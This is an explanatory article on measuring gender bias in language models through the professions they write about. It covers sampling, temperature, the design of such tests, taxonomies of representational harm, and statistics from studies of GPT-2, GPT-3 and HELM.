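# Testing language models for gender bias through the professions they write about

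## What a profession-gender test is

A profession-gender test measures how strongly a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, links a profession with women or with men. A researcher asks the model for many short texts about a plumber, for example, without specifying the plumber's gender, and counts how many of the plumbers are women. Repeating the count for librarians, engineers or nurses shows which jobs the model tends to give to women and which to men. English makes the counting easier because a story about one person rarely goes on for long without a first name or a "he" or "she".

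Researchers try to measure what they call profession-gender association, which is how much more often, or with how much higher probability, a model links a profession with one gender than with the other. They worry mainly about representational harm, the harm that a depiction of a group can do to its members.

### How a language model produces a story

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to give high probability to the tokens that actually follow. If a user supplies the text "The plumber picked up", called the prompt, the model might give 50% to "the", 30% to "his", 10% to "her" and the remainder to everything else. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random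 draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt gives a different story each time.

Once "his" or a name like Maria appears in the text, the model uses it in computing the probabilities of all later words, which tend to agree with it. One randomly chosen word early on therefore often settles the gender for the whole story. This makes a single story about a plumber named Dave very weak evidence, since a model that gave 40% of its plumbers a woman's name would still write about a man more often than not. To estimate that 40%, a researcher needs a lot of stories.

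The result also depends on a setting called the temperature. The program turns each candidate word's raw score z into a probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature, so lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring word more likely. Suppose the choice in the plumber story is between "his" at 70% and "her" at 30% when the temperature is 1. At 0.5 the same scores give 84% and 16%, and at 0.2 they give 99% and 1%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would therefore reduce the count from about 30 women among 100 plumbers to about one, with no change to the model itself.

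*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) dealt with this by generating stories at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) left all ten models on their default settings, because those are what most users get. The default settings seem better for studying what people read, and a range of temperatures for studying the model itself.

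A model that has had only this next-word training is a base model. It only continues text, so given the line "Write a story about a plumber", it may well add a second line about an electrician, as if continuing a list of school exercises. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained its open model family OLMo 3 in three stages: first on example requests with good answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. Other assistants have gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the answers to train the model.

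The institute publishes OLMo 3 as it stood after each stage of training, so Gadhia and colleagues could give nearly the same test to the base model and three post-trained versions. They instructed the post-trained versions to think of someone in a given job and write a narrative about that person's life. They gave the base model a first-person description ("I am thinking of someone who is a...") that broke off after words such as "The gardener is", for the model to continue. Some of the difference between the base model and the post-trained versions could therefore come from the wording rather than the training. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among the three post-trained versions, which all had the same prompt.

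### The five steps of a test

Suppose a researcher wants to test a chatbot with 100 stories about a plumber and 100 about a librarian.

The first step is to choose the professions. Titles like "businesswoman" don't work because they already specify the gender. To compare the stories with the real workforce, researchers also need to match each title to a category in official labour statistics, which can be awkward. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts writers and authors into one category, and Gadhia and colleagues had to compare their entrepreneurs with "Managers, all other". They used 15 professions, ranging from jobs that few women hold to jobs that few men hold. Chen and colleagues used 106, all of which also appear in an older study where people rated how male or female each job seemed to them.

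The researcher then writes the prompt. A gender-unspecified prompt names the profession and leaves the person's gender to the model, as in "Write a short story about a plumber". *Neutrality Bites* (2026) points out that stories are a popular format even in research that has no special interest in fiction. Chen and colleagues asked for "a story opening and setting, including the full name of the main character". They left out the word "gender" to hide the purpose of the test, in case a model adapts its answers when the purpose is plain. Gadhia and colleagues, by contrast, told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity.

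Researchers also use gender-specified prompts, such as "Write a short story about a woman who is a plumber". Because these prompts set the character's gender, researchers can't count how often the model chooses women or men. They instead compare how the model describes women and men who do the same job.

The third step is to run the plumber prompt 100 times and the librarian prompt 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation. In one long conversation, earlier stories would become part of the prompt for later ones, so a model that had just written about a plumber named Dave might be more likely to name the next one Maria. Chen and colleagues ran 75 separate sessions for every profession, for a total of 7,950 stories per model. Even with batches this large, results vary by chance. If 21% of a model's plumbers are women in the long run, a batch of 100 stories will have between 13% and 29% women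 about 19 times out of 20.

Next, each story needs a label of woman, man, or neither. One person could read 200 stories, but Chen and colleagues collected 79,500 from ten models. For sets too large to read, researchers use a gender classifier, which is a rule or a second model that assigns the labels. Chen and colleagues used a classifier based on the main character's name. Gadhia and colleagues had another language model label each story "male", "female" or "none".

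Say the labels for the invented stories come out like this:

| | Women | Men | Neither | Women's share of the labelled stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 20 | 76 | 4 | 21% |
| Librarian | 90 | 8 | 2 | 92% |

The fifth step compares these shares with a reference distribution, the gender shares that the researcher takes as the standard. If the standard is equal shares, the chatbot's share of women is 29 percentage points too low for plumbers and 42 points too high for librarians. The standard could instead be the workforce. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) draws on 2017 figures in which women made up 84% of US librarians. If we assume that women made up 3% of plumbers, the chatbot's share of women is too high for both jobs by this standard, by 18 points for plumbers and 8 for librarians.

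Researchers use both standards and disagree about which is right. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) treats a profession as balanced when it gets 12 stories about women and 12 about men, while *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports distances from US workforce shares for 41 occupations. The 71-point gap between the plumbers and the librarians is the same under either standard.

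### Where the idea came from

Researchers first measured this kind of association in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them. An algorithm sets the numbers based on which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took a word embedding built from Google News articles and subtracted the numbers for "he" from the numbers for "she". This gave them a direction in the space of words, and they measured how far each occupation lay along it. "Librarian" came fourth at the "she" end, behind "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist". "Maestro" and "skipper" came first and second at the "he" end.

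In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair one concept with another. They replaced reaction times with the closeness between words, and found that career words were closer to men's names and family words closer to women's. Narayanan describes a further result in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*. For 50 occupation words, each word's closeness to feminine words predicted quite accurately the percentage of US workers in that occupation who were women. An association of this sort can therefore be both a stereotype and a fairly good employment statistic, which remains a difficulty in testing today's models.

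An embedding doesn't produce text, though, and people who use a chatbot see only its text. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) notes that outsiders also mostly cannot access the internal numbers of large commercial models, which leaves them with only the output.

Work on generated text began in earnest with *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019). It tested how GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, completed sentence openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". These prompts fix the gender and leave the occupation open, whereas a request for a story about a plumber fixes the occupation and leaves the gender open. The profession prompts in BOLD, a large public collection available by 2021, also name a job without specifying a gender.

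### Pronoun, sentence-pair and hiring tests

Several other tests of language systems are also called gender bias tests. They measure different things, so a good score on one of them doesn't guarantee a good score on a profession-gender test.

In a pronoun test, the system reads a finished sentence and has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), presents a test set called Winogender. In one of its sentences, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and other versions use "he" or "they". WinoBias, by Zhao and colleagues, puts two occupations into each sentence, and a system passes if it is equally accurate whether or not the pronoun matches the majority gender of the job.

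*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) contrasts its approach with that of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which supply ready-made sentences, some more stereotypical than others. The model does not have to write anything, because the score depends on which sentence it rates as more probable.

In hiring tests, the model picks or ranks applicants based on their résumés or names. Here the researcher controls the gender, usually through the name, and the concern is allocational harm, which occurs when a system withholds something like a job from members of a group.

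## The harms the tests are meant to reveal

If a chatbot's story about a plumber named Dave harms women, it does so through the picture it gives of plumbers or of women, not by denying anyone a job. *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, calls the first kind of harm representational and the second allocational. Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distinction to a larger audience that December in a lecture at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

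Gizmodo's report on the lecture, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, quotes her on both kinds of harm. Allocational harms withhold "a certain opportunity or resource", and her example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", and they can happen even when nobody loses a loan or a job. One of her cases involved both. Latanya Sweeney had reported in 2013 that web searches for typically Black names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements are a representational harm because they tie Black people to crime. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees the advertisement and rejects them, there is also an allocational harm.

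Allocational harms, such as a bank refusing a mortgage, are easier to study than representational harms because they happen at a particular time and researchers can count them. According to Packt Hub's notes on the lecture, Crawford described representational harm as a long process that affects attitudes and beliefs and is hard to track. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) reports that she also placed it at the root of all allocational harm.

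Anyone who tests language models can be tempted to make that last claim, because it makes a finding about stories seem as serious as a lost job. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that in many of them, researchers justified work on stereotypes by imagining effects on résumé screening, often without measuring any. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

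Blodgett and colleagues recommended treating representational harms as "harmful in their own right", because language helps keep some groups below others. By their definition, a system causes representational harm when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

### Stereotype, misrepresentation and denigration

A stereotype is a generalisation that ties a trait or role to a social group and that people or programs apply to the group's members. For example, a model applies the stereotype "women are caring" when it makes every female surgeon in its stories gentle with her patients. A stereotype can be flattering, and it can be true of many members of the group.

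Misrepresentation means giving a false picture of who belongs to a group or what its members are like. If a model writes a thousand stories about plumbers and none of the plumbers is a woman, the stories misrepresent who works as a plumber, because some plumbers are women. If the stories include women but they always have to call a male colleague to finish the job, the stories misrepresent women's ability to do the work.

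Denigration is language that demeans or insults a group or its members. Slurs are the clearest example, but a narrator who calls a plumber "surprisingly competent for a woman" also denigrates women, without using any word that a filter for offensive language would catch.

Three related terms are easy to confuse with these. Under-representation means that a group's share is lower than in the reference distribution the researcher chose.

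Erasure leaves out a group or its experience, or denies that it exists. It can happen even when the group is visible. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that tags photographs, describes a picture of women suffragists marching that gets only the tags "people", "walking" and "street". The tags don't indicate that the marchers are women or why that matters.

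An exclusionary norm treats one group as the standard case and so excludes others. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the phrase "both genders", which excludes non-binary people. It also cites translation software that turns the English "I am happy" into the masculine French "je suis heureux" when the speaker's gender is unknown.

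### Where the taxonomies disagree

Researchers disagree on whether a stereotype has to be negative. Blodgett and colleagues write of "negative generalizations", and Gallegos and colleagues describe negative and "generally immutable abstractions" about a group. Corvi, Washington and colleagues also include positive and neutral stereotypes in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025). They say a text stereotypes a group when it presents the members as like each other and unlike other people, and treats some characteristic as the mark of a genuine member.

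Misrepresentation is even less clearly defined. Blodgett and colleagues use the term for language that gives a wrong idea of how groups are distributed in the population. Gallegos and colleagues define it as generalising to a group from an incomplete or unrepresentative sample, but their example is a chatbot that answers "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentions being an autistic father. That reply expresses an attitude and has no obvious connection to sampling.

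Recent papers still define misrepresentation differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the definition worded in terms of samples. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) groups misrepresentation with sampling bias as a flaw in a dataset. In *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of bias in Indian contexts, it means portraying an identity inaccurately or unfairly, for example by suggesting a meat dish to a community known for vegetarianism. Two papers that both report misrepresentation may therefore have measured different things.

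Researchers also do not always draw the line between allocational and representational harm in the same place. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe a model that performs better on one gender's data as an allocational problem, but their table of representational bias includes speech recognition that works better for male voices. Blodgett and colleagues classify such differences in performance as representational harm.

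Sun and colleagues sort their examples into denigration, stereotyping, recognition and under-representation, four of the five types of harm in Crawford's lecture. The fifth was ex-nomination, in which a dominant group goes unnamed because people take it as the norm. Most examples fall into several categories. A model that assigns a higher probability to "He is doctor" than to "She is doctor" falls under all but denigration. The word-embedding analogy that pairs men with computer programmers and women with homemakers falls under all four, although Sun and colleagues define denigration as the use of derogatory terms and "homemaker" is not usually a derogatory term.

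### Four hard cases

Suppose women hold 90% of a country's nursing jobs, and a model that has learned this from its training text writes 90% of its nurses as women. The model represents the workforce accurately, but it is less clear whether it stereotypes anyone. The 90% figure describes nurses, while the stereotype that nursing is women's work is about women and men in general, and most women are not nurses.

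Accurate output can still cause harm. Katzman and colleagues discuss tagging software that tends to give men tags for their professions and women tags for their appearance. Even if every tag is correct, they argue, the pattern supports the belief that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women. Similarly, even if the model is accurate in making 90% of its nurses women, someone who reads ten of its nurse stories has a 35% chance of seeing only women. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) count narrowing the range of occupations a person considers as a harm. They also mention male nurses, whose competence and masculinity other people question.

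A second model writes 95% of its engineers as women, in a country where women hold 16% of engineering jobs. This is misrepresentation whether the reference distribution is the workforce or equal shares, and it reverses the usual stereotype. Men are under-represented in Sun and colleagues' sense, a "disproportionately low representation of a specific group". The case for a representational harm to men is weaker on Crawford's definition, because such a harm has to reinforce a group's subordination and men are not subordinate in engineering. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) excludes men because it covers only groups that often face oppression or prejudice, and its list includes women but not men.

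Chien and Danks discuss a milder version, in which a chatbot that used to depict only White or Asian men as computer scientists starts to depict other people too. Some men may then find it harder to see themselves in the job. Chien and Danks reply that these men had no just claim to the advantage, which came from a biased history, and take as their moral baseline that anyone with the right skills and knowledge can be a computer scientist. This reasoning supports a move towards balance, but it seems to stop applying well before 95%, where men are the ones left out.

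These stories may also harm women, because a reader who knew engineering only from them would not know that women in the field are rare or that some have had a hard time there. Katzman and colleagues warn that forcing equal distributions can deny the role group membership plays in people's lives, which they class as a form of erasure.

In the third case, a model writes about 50 female and 50 male surgeons, and calls many of the women but none of the men compassionate and inspiring. This counts as a stereotype under Corvi and colleagues' definition, but not under Gallegos and colleagues', which requires something negative. Corvi and colleagues name benevolent sexism, a favourable attitude to women that still assigns them a limited role, as one kind of positive stereotyping. They also list "glorifying" people, or reducing them to one flattering trait, as a way of demeaning them.

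Chien and Danks point to research on "model minorities", groups with a reputation for success, whose members may suffer stress and low self-esteem because of that reputation. The broader definition seems better for testing stories. When only women receive a certain kind of praise, readers still learn what to expect of women, and the male surgeons don't receive that praise even though some of them presumably deserve it.

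The last case is a single story about a plumber named Dave. It contains no insult or falsehood, and a novelist could publish it without anyone objecting. But a popular model can produce a million similar stories, and Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which classifies particular outputs, would need some adaptation to deal with distributions of outputs.

Chien and Danks write that a tiny effect on one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not call for action, but the sum of such effects over a whole group may. If a million girls each read one such story and each became 0.001 percentage points less likely to train as a plumber, there would be about ten fewer female plumbers, and none of the ten could trace her choice to the story.

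Scale also keeps readers from seeing the false picture that researchers measure, because it is in the whole collection of stories and no reader goes through them all. Chien and Danks make the same point about balanced output, arguing that if a system shows 100 male computer scientists, then 100 women, then 100 genderqueer people, most users will look only at the first few.

### Which measurement can detect which harm

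*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), a collection of gender bias tests for language models, calculates two measures from the same set of character profiles. The first is the share of characters who are men. The second is how closely the characters' genders follow occupational stereotypes, which Pikuliak takes from people's ratings of jobs in a 2003 study. Unlike most of the taxonomies, *GenderBench* classifies only the first as representational harm and puts stereotyping in a separate category.

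Two hypothetical models show why measures of overall gender balance and stereotyping can disagree. The first makes 20% of its plumbers and 80% of its librarians women. Women average 50% across the two jobs, but the model follows the stereotype closely. The second makes 80% of the characters in both jobs women. It treats the two jobs alike, but only 20% of the characters in each are men.

| What the researcher measures | Harm it can reveal | What it leaves out |
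|---|---|---|
| Women's share within a profession, against a reference distribution | Misrepresentation through make-up; under-representation | How the stories describe the women |
| Difference in women's share between professions | Stereotypes about who does which job | A general shortage of women or men |
| Share of characters who are neither women nor men | Erasure of non-binary people; exclusionary norms | How the stories describe them |
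| Words used for women and for men in the same profession | Stereotypes about traits; misrepresentation through content; denigration | Who gets the job in the first place |

Researchers don't always use the same name for the harm a count reveals. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad testing project, compares how often models mention different demographic groups and treats the results as signs of erasure and over-representation. A low count of women can indicate erasure, but it can't show whether the few women mentioned appear only as wives and assistants.

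Counting characters by gender cannot detect denigration, because a model could make half of its plumbers women and still insult them all. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *More of the Same* that adding women to the stories may even make matters worse if the descriptions of them are bad.

Katzman and colleagues compared five ways of measuring bias in image tagging with four types of harm and found that each could detect all four. Their example of detecting demeaning treatment by counting uses the tag "beautiful", which the software might apply more often to white people than to others. That is a count of descriptions, comparable to the last row of the table. They conclude that nobody can infer from a method which harm a researcher had in mind, and they ask researchers to name it.

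### Whether a depiction is itself a harm

Katzman and colleagues hold that a system does representational harm when it helps to reproduce a harmful social hierarchy by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to a lower position in society. This harms the group's standing and therefore all of its members, including a woman who has never used the system. They accept that the outputs influence what people believe. But under their account, a researcher can look for the harm in the outputs, without having to find a particular person whom a particular output has damaged.

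Chien and Danks call most existing definitions "behaviorist" because the definitions focus on what an observer can see and neglect what happens in people's minds. In their view, the harm is a change in how people think and feel about a group, including their own, that may hurt someone. A biased output or a hostile act is only evidence of such a change. In one of their examples, an applicant gets a loan even though an algorithm has marked them as a credit risk. The applicant has lost no money but may come to think less of themselves.

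They have two main objections to the other approach. First, it assumes that people who come across a negative association will accept it, when readers have their own critical judgement and experience. Second, an association may be acceptable as a description. A model that links little education with poor creditworthiness could be describing the economy correctly, and the information might help a government design better policy.

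On this view, the harm is very hard to measure. Researchers would need to question people before and after they use a chatbot, perhaps follow them for years, and work out which changes the chatbot caused. Chien and Danks expect that researchers will often have to rely on behaviour as indirect evidence instead.

Corvi and colleagues try to keep both parts by separating what a system does from its effects. They count representational harm as an effect, but they hold that one such effect, the entrenchment of a hierarchy, occurs as soon as the system produces the output. Changes in belief may come then or later. Taken literally, this means that 79,500 test stories would entrench a hierarchy even if only a classifier ever processed them. That is hard to accept, and on Chien and Danks's view those stories would harm nobody.

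If a chatbot makes a contemptuous remark about women and the woman reading it laughs, her opinion of herself may not change, but many people would still say that the remark wronged her. Katzman and colleagues' account therefore fits denigration well, but it fits gender counts less well, because each story in the count may be unobjectionable and the case against the whole set depends largely on how such stories affect readers.

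### The argument behind the tests

Suppose a researcher finds that women make up 21% of a model's plumbers and concludes that the model harms people. The argument needs four premises:

1. The score reflects a stable tendency of the model. A new batch of stories, or a slightly different prompt, would give a similar figure.
2. The tendency appears in ordinary use. People who ask the model for a bedtime story or a training manual also get mostly male plumbers.
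3. The tendency affects readers. It changes what they believe about plumbers, whom they picture in the job, or whether they can imagine doing it themselves. Someone who sides with Katzman and colleagues would put the effect on women's standing as a group in place of these changes.
4. The effect is bad for someone, such as a girl who gives up the idea of becoming a plumber or a woman whose customers doubt that she can fix a boiler.

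## Association: four ways to define and compute it

The 21% in that argument is the share of women among the plumbers a model writes about. A researcher could also measure the share of plumbers among the women it writes about. People call both figures an association between plumbing and gender, but the two can indicate opposite associations. Some researchers compute their figures from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, while others have it write many texts and count the women and plumbers in them.

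### Gender given profession, or profession given gender

Suppose a model writes stories with 1,000 women and 9,000 men, and makes 3% of the women and 0.5% of the men nurses. A woman in these stories is six times as likely as a man to be a nurse, which suggests that the model treats nursing as women's work. But because there are nine times as many men as women, 45 of the 75 nurses are men and only 30 (40%) are women.

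Bayes' rule connects the two results. It is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other:

P(woman | nurse) / P(man | nurse) = [P(nurse | woman) / P(nurse | man)] × [P(woman) / P(man)]

The vertical bar stands for "given". The first factor on the right is 6, and the second is 1/9 because there is one woman for every nine men. Their product is 2/3, which means 40% women and 60% men. The factor of 1/9 reflects only how many women the model writes about in general, and it lowers women's share of every job.

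That factor is the same for all jobs, so it cancels out when we compare two jobs. Suppose the same model makes 0.5% of its women and 3% of its men carpenters, or 5 women and 270 men. The odds that a nurse is a woman are then 36 times the odds that a carpenter is (2/3 divided by 1/54). The other direction, which divides the percentage of women who have each job by the percentage of men who do, also gives 36 (6 divided by 1/6). Within one set of stories, the two directions therefore always give the same ratio between two jobs, even when they differ on which gender a job is associated with.

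Researchers who measure the two directions separately need two prompts, such as "The nurse was a" and "The woman worked as a". A model's completions of these prompts may be inconsistent with each other, so in practice the two measurements can also rank the jobs differently.

The choice of direction should depend on the harm being studied. The share of plumbers who are women is relevant if the worry is that readers will picture every plumber as a man. A researcher who worries that girls reading about women will find only nurses and waitresses needs to know how the women are spread across jobs.

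### Reading probabilities or counting texts

In the first section's example, a model continued "The plumber picked up" with "his" 30% of the time and "her" 10% of the time. A researcher with access to these probabilities can calculate that "his" accounts for 75% of the two words' combined probability, without generating 100 stories and with no sampling error.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this type. The prompt is an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". The test adds up the model's probabilities for a list of male words, such as "his", "boy" and "masculinity", and does the same for a list of female words. It then rescales the two sums so that they add up to 1.

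Rescaling hides how much probability the gendered words originally had. A model that assigned 0.3% to "his" and 0.1% to "her" would also come out at 75%, although it would hardly ever write either word there. This seems a real risk with a prompt like "accountant is", which few people would continue with "his". *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) adds the probabilities of "he" and "she" and uses the sum to judge whether a test sentence is natural.

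The next word may also not reveal anyone's gender. A story could begin "The plumber picked up the phone" and not give her name until the second sentence. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. To calculate the exact share of female plumbers, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all possible stories with a female plumber, and there are far too many. The researcher can instead estimate the share by generating stories and counting those with a female plumber.

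*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its tool, TreeTracer, takes an opening such as "She decided to work as", replaces "She" with a series of names, and generates hundreds of continuations. It then merges these into a branching diagram that keeps the model's probability at each step.

Counting also requires a decision about whether to include texts that reveal no gender. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports how often 22 models use "he", "she" and "they" for different occupations. For male-oriented jobs, GPT-4 produced "he" 48% of the time and seldom "she" or "they". If we assume that "she" appeared 4% of the time, "he" would make up 48% of all outputs but 92% of those with "he" or "she". Both percentages are correct, so a paper needs to make clear which one it reports.

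Gadhia and colleagues left out the stories labelled "none" and expressed their counts as odds. The odds that OLMo 3 made its character a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training and 3.14 times the base model's after the last. For a job in which the base model made 20% of characters women, the share would rise to 37% and then to 44%.

The calculation uses the same training multiplier for all 15 occupations, so it can't show whether training changed some more than others. Each occupation also has its own multiplier, which compares it with "artist". These range from 0.006 for carpenters to 8.21 for secretaries, a far larger difference than any stage of training made.

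### GPT-3 and the average log-ratio

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a base model, in 2020, its researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. They compared the probability that the next word would be one such as "woman" or "female" with the probability that it would be one such as "man" or "male". The male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations, including banker, legislator, mason and sheriff. The female words were more likely for occupations such as midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper.

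They then combined all the occupations into one number:

average bias = (1/n) × Σ log [P(female words | prompt) / P(male words | prompt)]

Here n is the number of occupations, and Σ means summing over all of them. The logarithm makes the scores symmetric around 0. A job scores 0 if female and male words are equally likely, and it scores as far above 0 when female words are twice as likely as it does below 0 when male words are twice as likely.

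OpenAI also put the word "competent" or "incompetent" before the occupation:

| Prompt | Average log-ratio | Male words compared with female words |
|---|---|---|
| "The detective was a" | −1.11 | 3.0 times as likely |
| "The competent detective was a" | −2.14 | 8.5 times as likely |
| "The incompetent detective was a" | −1.15 | 3.2 times as likely |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning. OpenAI wrote only "log", and with base 10 the figures would be 13, 138 and 14. The column's figures are geometric means, so if male words were nine times as likely as female words for one job and equally likely for another, the average would be three.

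"Competent" in the prompt made GPT-3's male lean 2.8 times as strong, while "incompetent" barely changed it. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3 linked competence with men, because other words in a prompt can have an effect of similar size. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) put every profession in a set into each of 17 sentence openings. "He" was on average 1.5 times as likely as "she" after "The [profession] cried because", and 4.0 times as likely after "The [profession] drove because". Crying and driving have gender associations of their own, as competence may, and the score combines them with the job's association.

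Even changing one word of the prompt can affect the conclusion. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, uses the same kind of log-ratio. With the prompt "The [occupation] was a", bias fell slightly as models got larger, but it did not with "is" in place of "was".

A further problem is that averaging lets jobs that lean female cancel out jobs that lean male. One model might make male words three times as likely for every job, while another makes them three times as likely for half of the jobs and a third as likely for the rest. The first model treats all jobs alike and has an average of −1.1. The second has an average of 0, even though it strictly divides jobs into men's and women's.

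*Scaling Language Models* also considers the average absolute value of the log-ratios. This detects the second model's bias, but it gives both models a score of 1.1, even though the bias varies between jobs in only one of them.

A better way to separate the two models is to divide out each one's general preference for "he", as *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate* does, following earlier work. The researcher replaces the profession with a blank, reads the probabilities of "he" and "she" again, and uses them as the baseline. The model that favours men equally in every job then scores 0 for each job, and the other keeps its high scores. By Bayes' rule, dividing by the baseline also converts the odds of each gender within a profession into the relative chance that a woman or a man has that profession. In the nurse example, dividing the odds of 2/3 by the general odds of 1/9 shows that a woman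 was 6 times as likely as a man to be a nurse.

GPT-3's uncorrected score captures the model's general male default, which also matters because readers see the women and men the model actually writes about. But a single average can't separate this general lean from the part that depends on the job.

### GPT-2 and the jobs it gave to women and men

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) specified the gender in the prompt and counted the jobs that appeared in the model's completions. They used the smallest version of GPT-2 on its default settings because it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Sheng and colleagues had used similar prompts in 2019 but scored the tone of the completions instead of counting jobs.

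Their basic prompts were "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a". Other prompts added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, as in "The Buddhist man works as a". They ran each of these 28 prompts 7,000 times. They also ran prompts with 200 popular first names from around the world 1,000 times each, for a total of 396,000 completions. A program then extracted the job titles. It found none in 10.6% of the sentences with a stated identity and 19.6% of those with a name, so these sentences were excluded.

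GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men. Eight jobs made up half of the results for women, compared with 16 for men. The top five for women were waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher, which accounted for 41% of the results for women. In US labour data, the five most common jobs for women account for 17% of women. For men, the top five jobs accounted for 24% of GPT-2's results and 14% in the labour data.

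Kirk and colleagues then examined whether combinations of identities had effects beyond the separate effects of gender and the other trait. They fitted 262 logistic regressions, which use the identities in the prompt to predict how likely a particular job is. Being a woman made a statistically significant difference in 59% to 71% of them, depending on the other trait. The combinations did so in about a third, and improved the accuracy of the predictions much less.

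Some combinations of gender with race or religion still produced striking results. In GPT-2's output, 5% of Black women were prostitutes, making it one of their five most common jobs, and 4% of Buddhist men were monks. Kirk and colleagues estimated that every Buddhist centre in the United States would need more than 70 monks for the real share to be that high.

To compare GPT-2 with the real workforce, the study had to convert the jobs GPT-2 gave women and men into the share of women in each job. It used equal numbers of prompts about women and men, so it rescaled the results to match each group's share of US workers. In Bayes' rule, this means using women's share of the US workforce as the prior probability of a woman.

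This choice can change the result a great deal. In the nurse example, 10% of the people the model wrote about were women, and 40% of its nurses were. If we replace that 10% with 47%, roughly women's share of the US workforce, the share of nurses who are women rises to 84%. The rescaled results therefore describe the jobs GPT-2 would assign to a workforce with the usual American mix of women and men. We can't infer from them whether a story about a nurse would be about a woman, because GPT-2 might write about far fewer women when it isn't given the gender.

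After this adjustment, GPT-2 was fairly close to the US data. When jobs were ranked by women's share, the model's ranking matched the real one with a score of 0.628, where 1 is perfect agreement. If anything, the model separated women and men into different jobs less than the labour market did. It overestimated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where women held less than a quarter of positions, and underestimated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they held more than three quarters.

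A model can give the job of nurse to too many women and still get the share of women among nurses about right, if it also gives the job to too many men. GPT-2 gave it to 11% of women, compared with 4% in the United States. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the model's repeated use of the same few jobs for women was more of a problem than which jobs it gave them. Measuring only the share of women among nurses would miss this repetition.

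### HELM and words in the same text

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, usually known as HELM, uses text that a model writes for other tasks, such as summarising news articles, so it doesn't need a prompt about professions. It finds the outputs that mention a given profession and counts every word in them that appears on a list of 20 male words ("he", "father", "nephew") or a list of 20 female words ("she", "mother", "niece").

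For a profession t, let m be the male words' share of these counts and f the female words' share. The score measures their distance from equal shares:

score(t) = ½ × (|m − ½| + |f − ½|)

The vertical lines mean the sign does not matter. With two genders, the score is the distance between the male share and one half, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The model's overall score is the average over a long list of professions.

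HELM's own example has three sentences about a mathematician. One uses both "his" and "he" for the same man, another contains one "his", and the third contains one "her". That makes three male words and one female word, so m is ¾, f is ¼ and the score is 0.25. If we counted the two men and one woman instead of the words, m would be ⅔, which is closer to ½, and the score would be 0.17.

The counted words may not refer to the person with the job. "The plumber drove his mother and her sister to the station" contains one male word ("his") and three female ones ("mother", "her" and "sister"), so it counts mostly towards women even though the plumber is a man. A story may also contain none of the counted words. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

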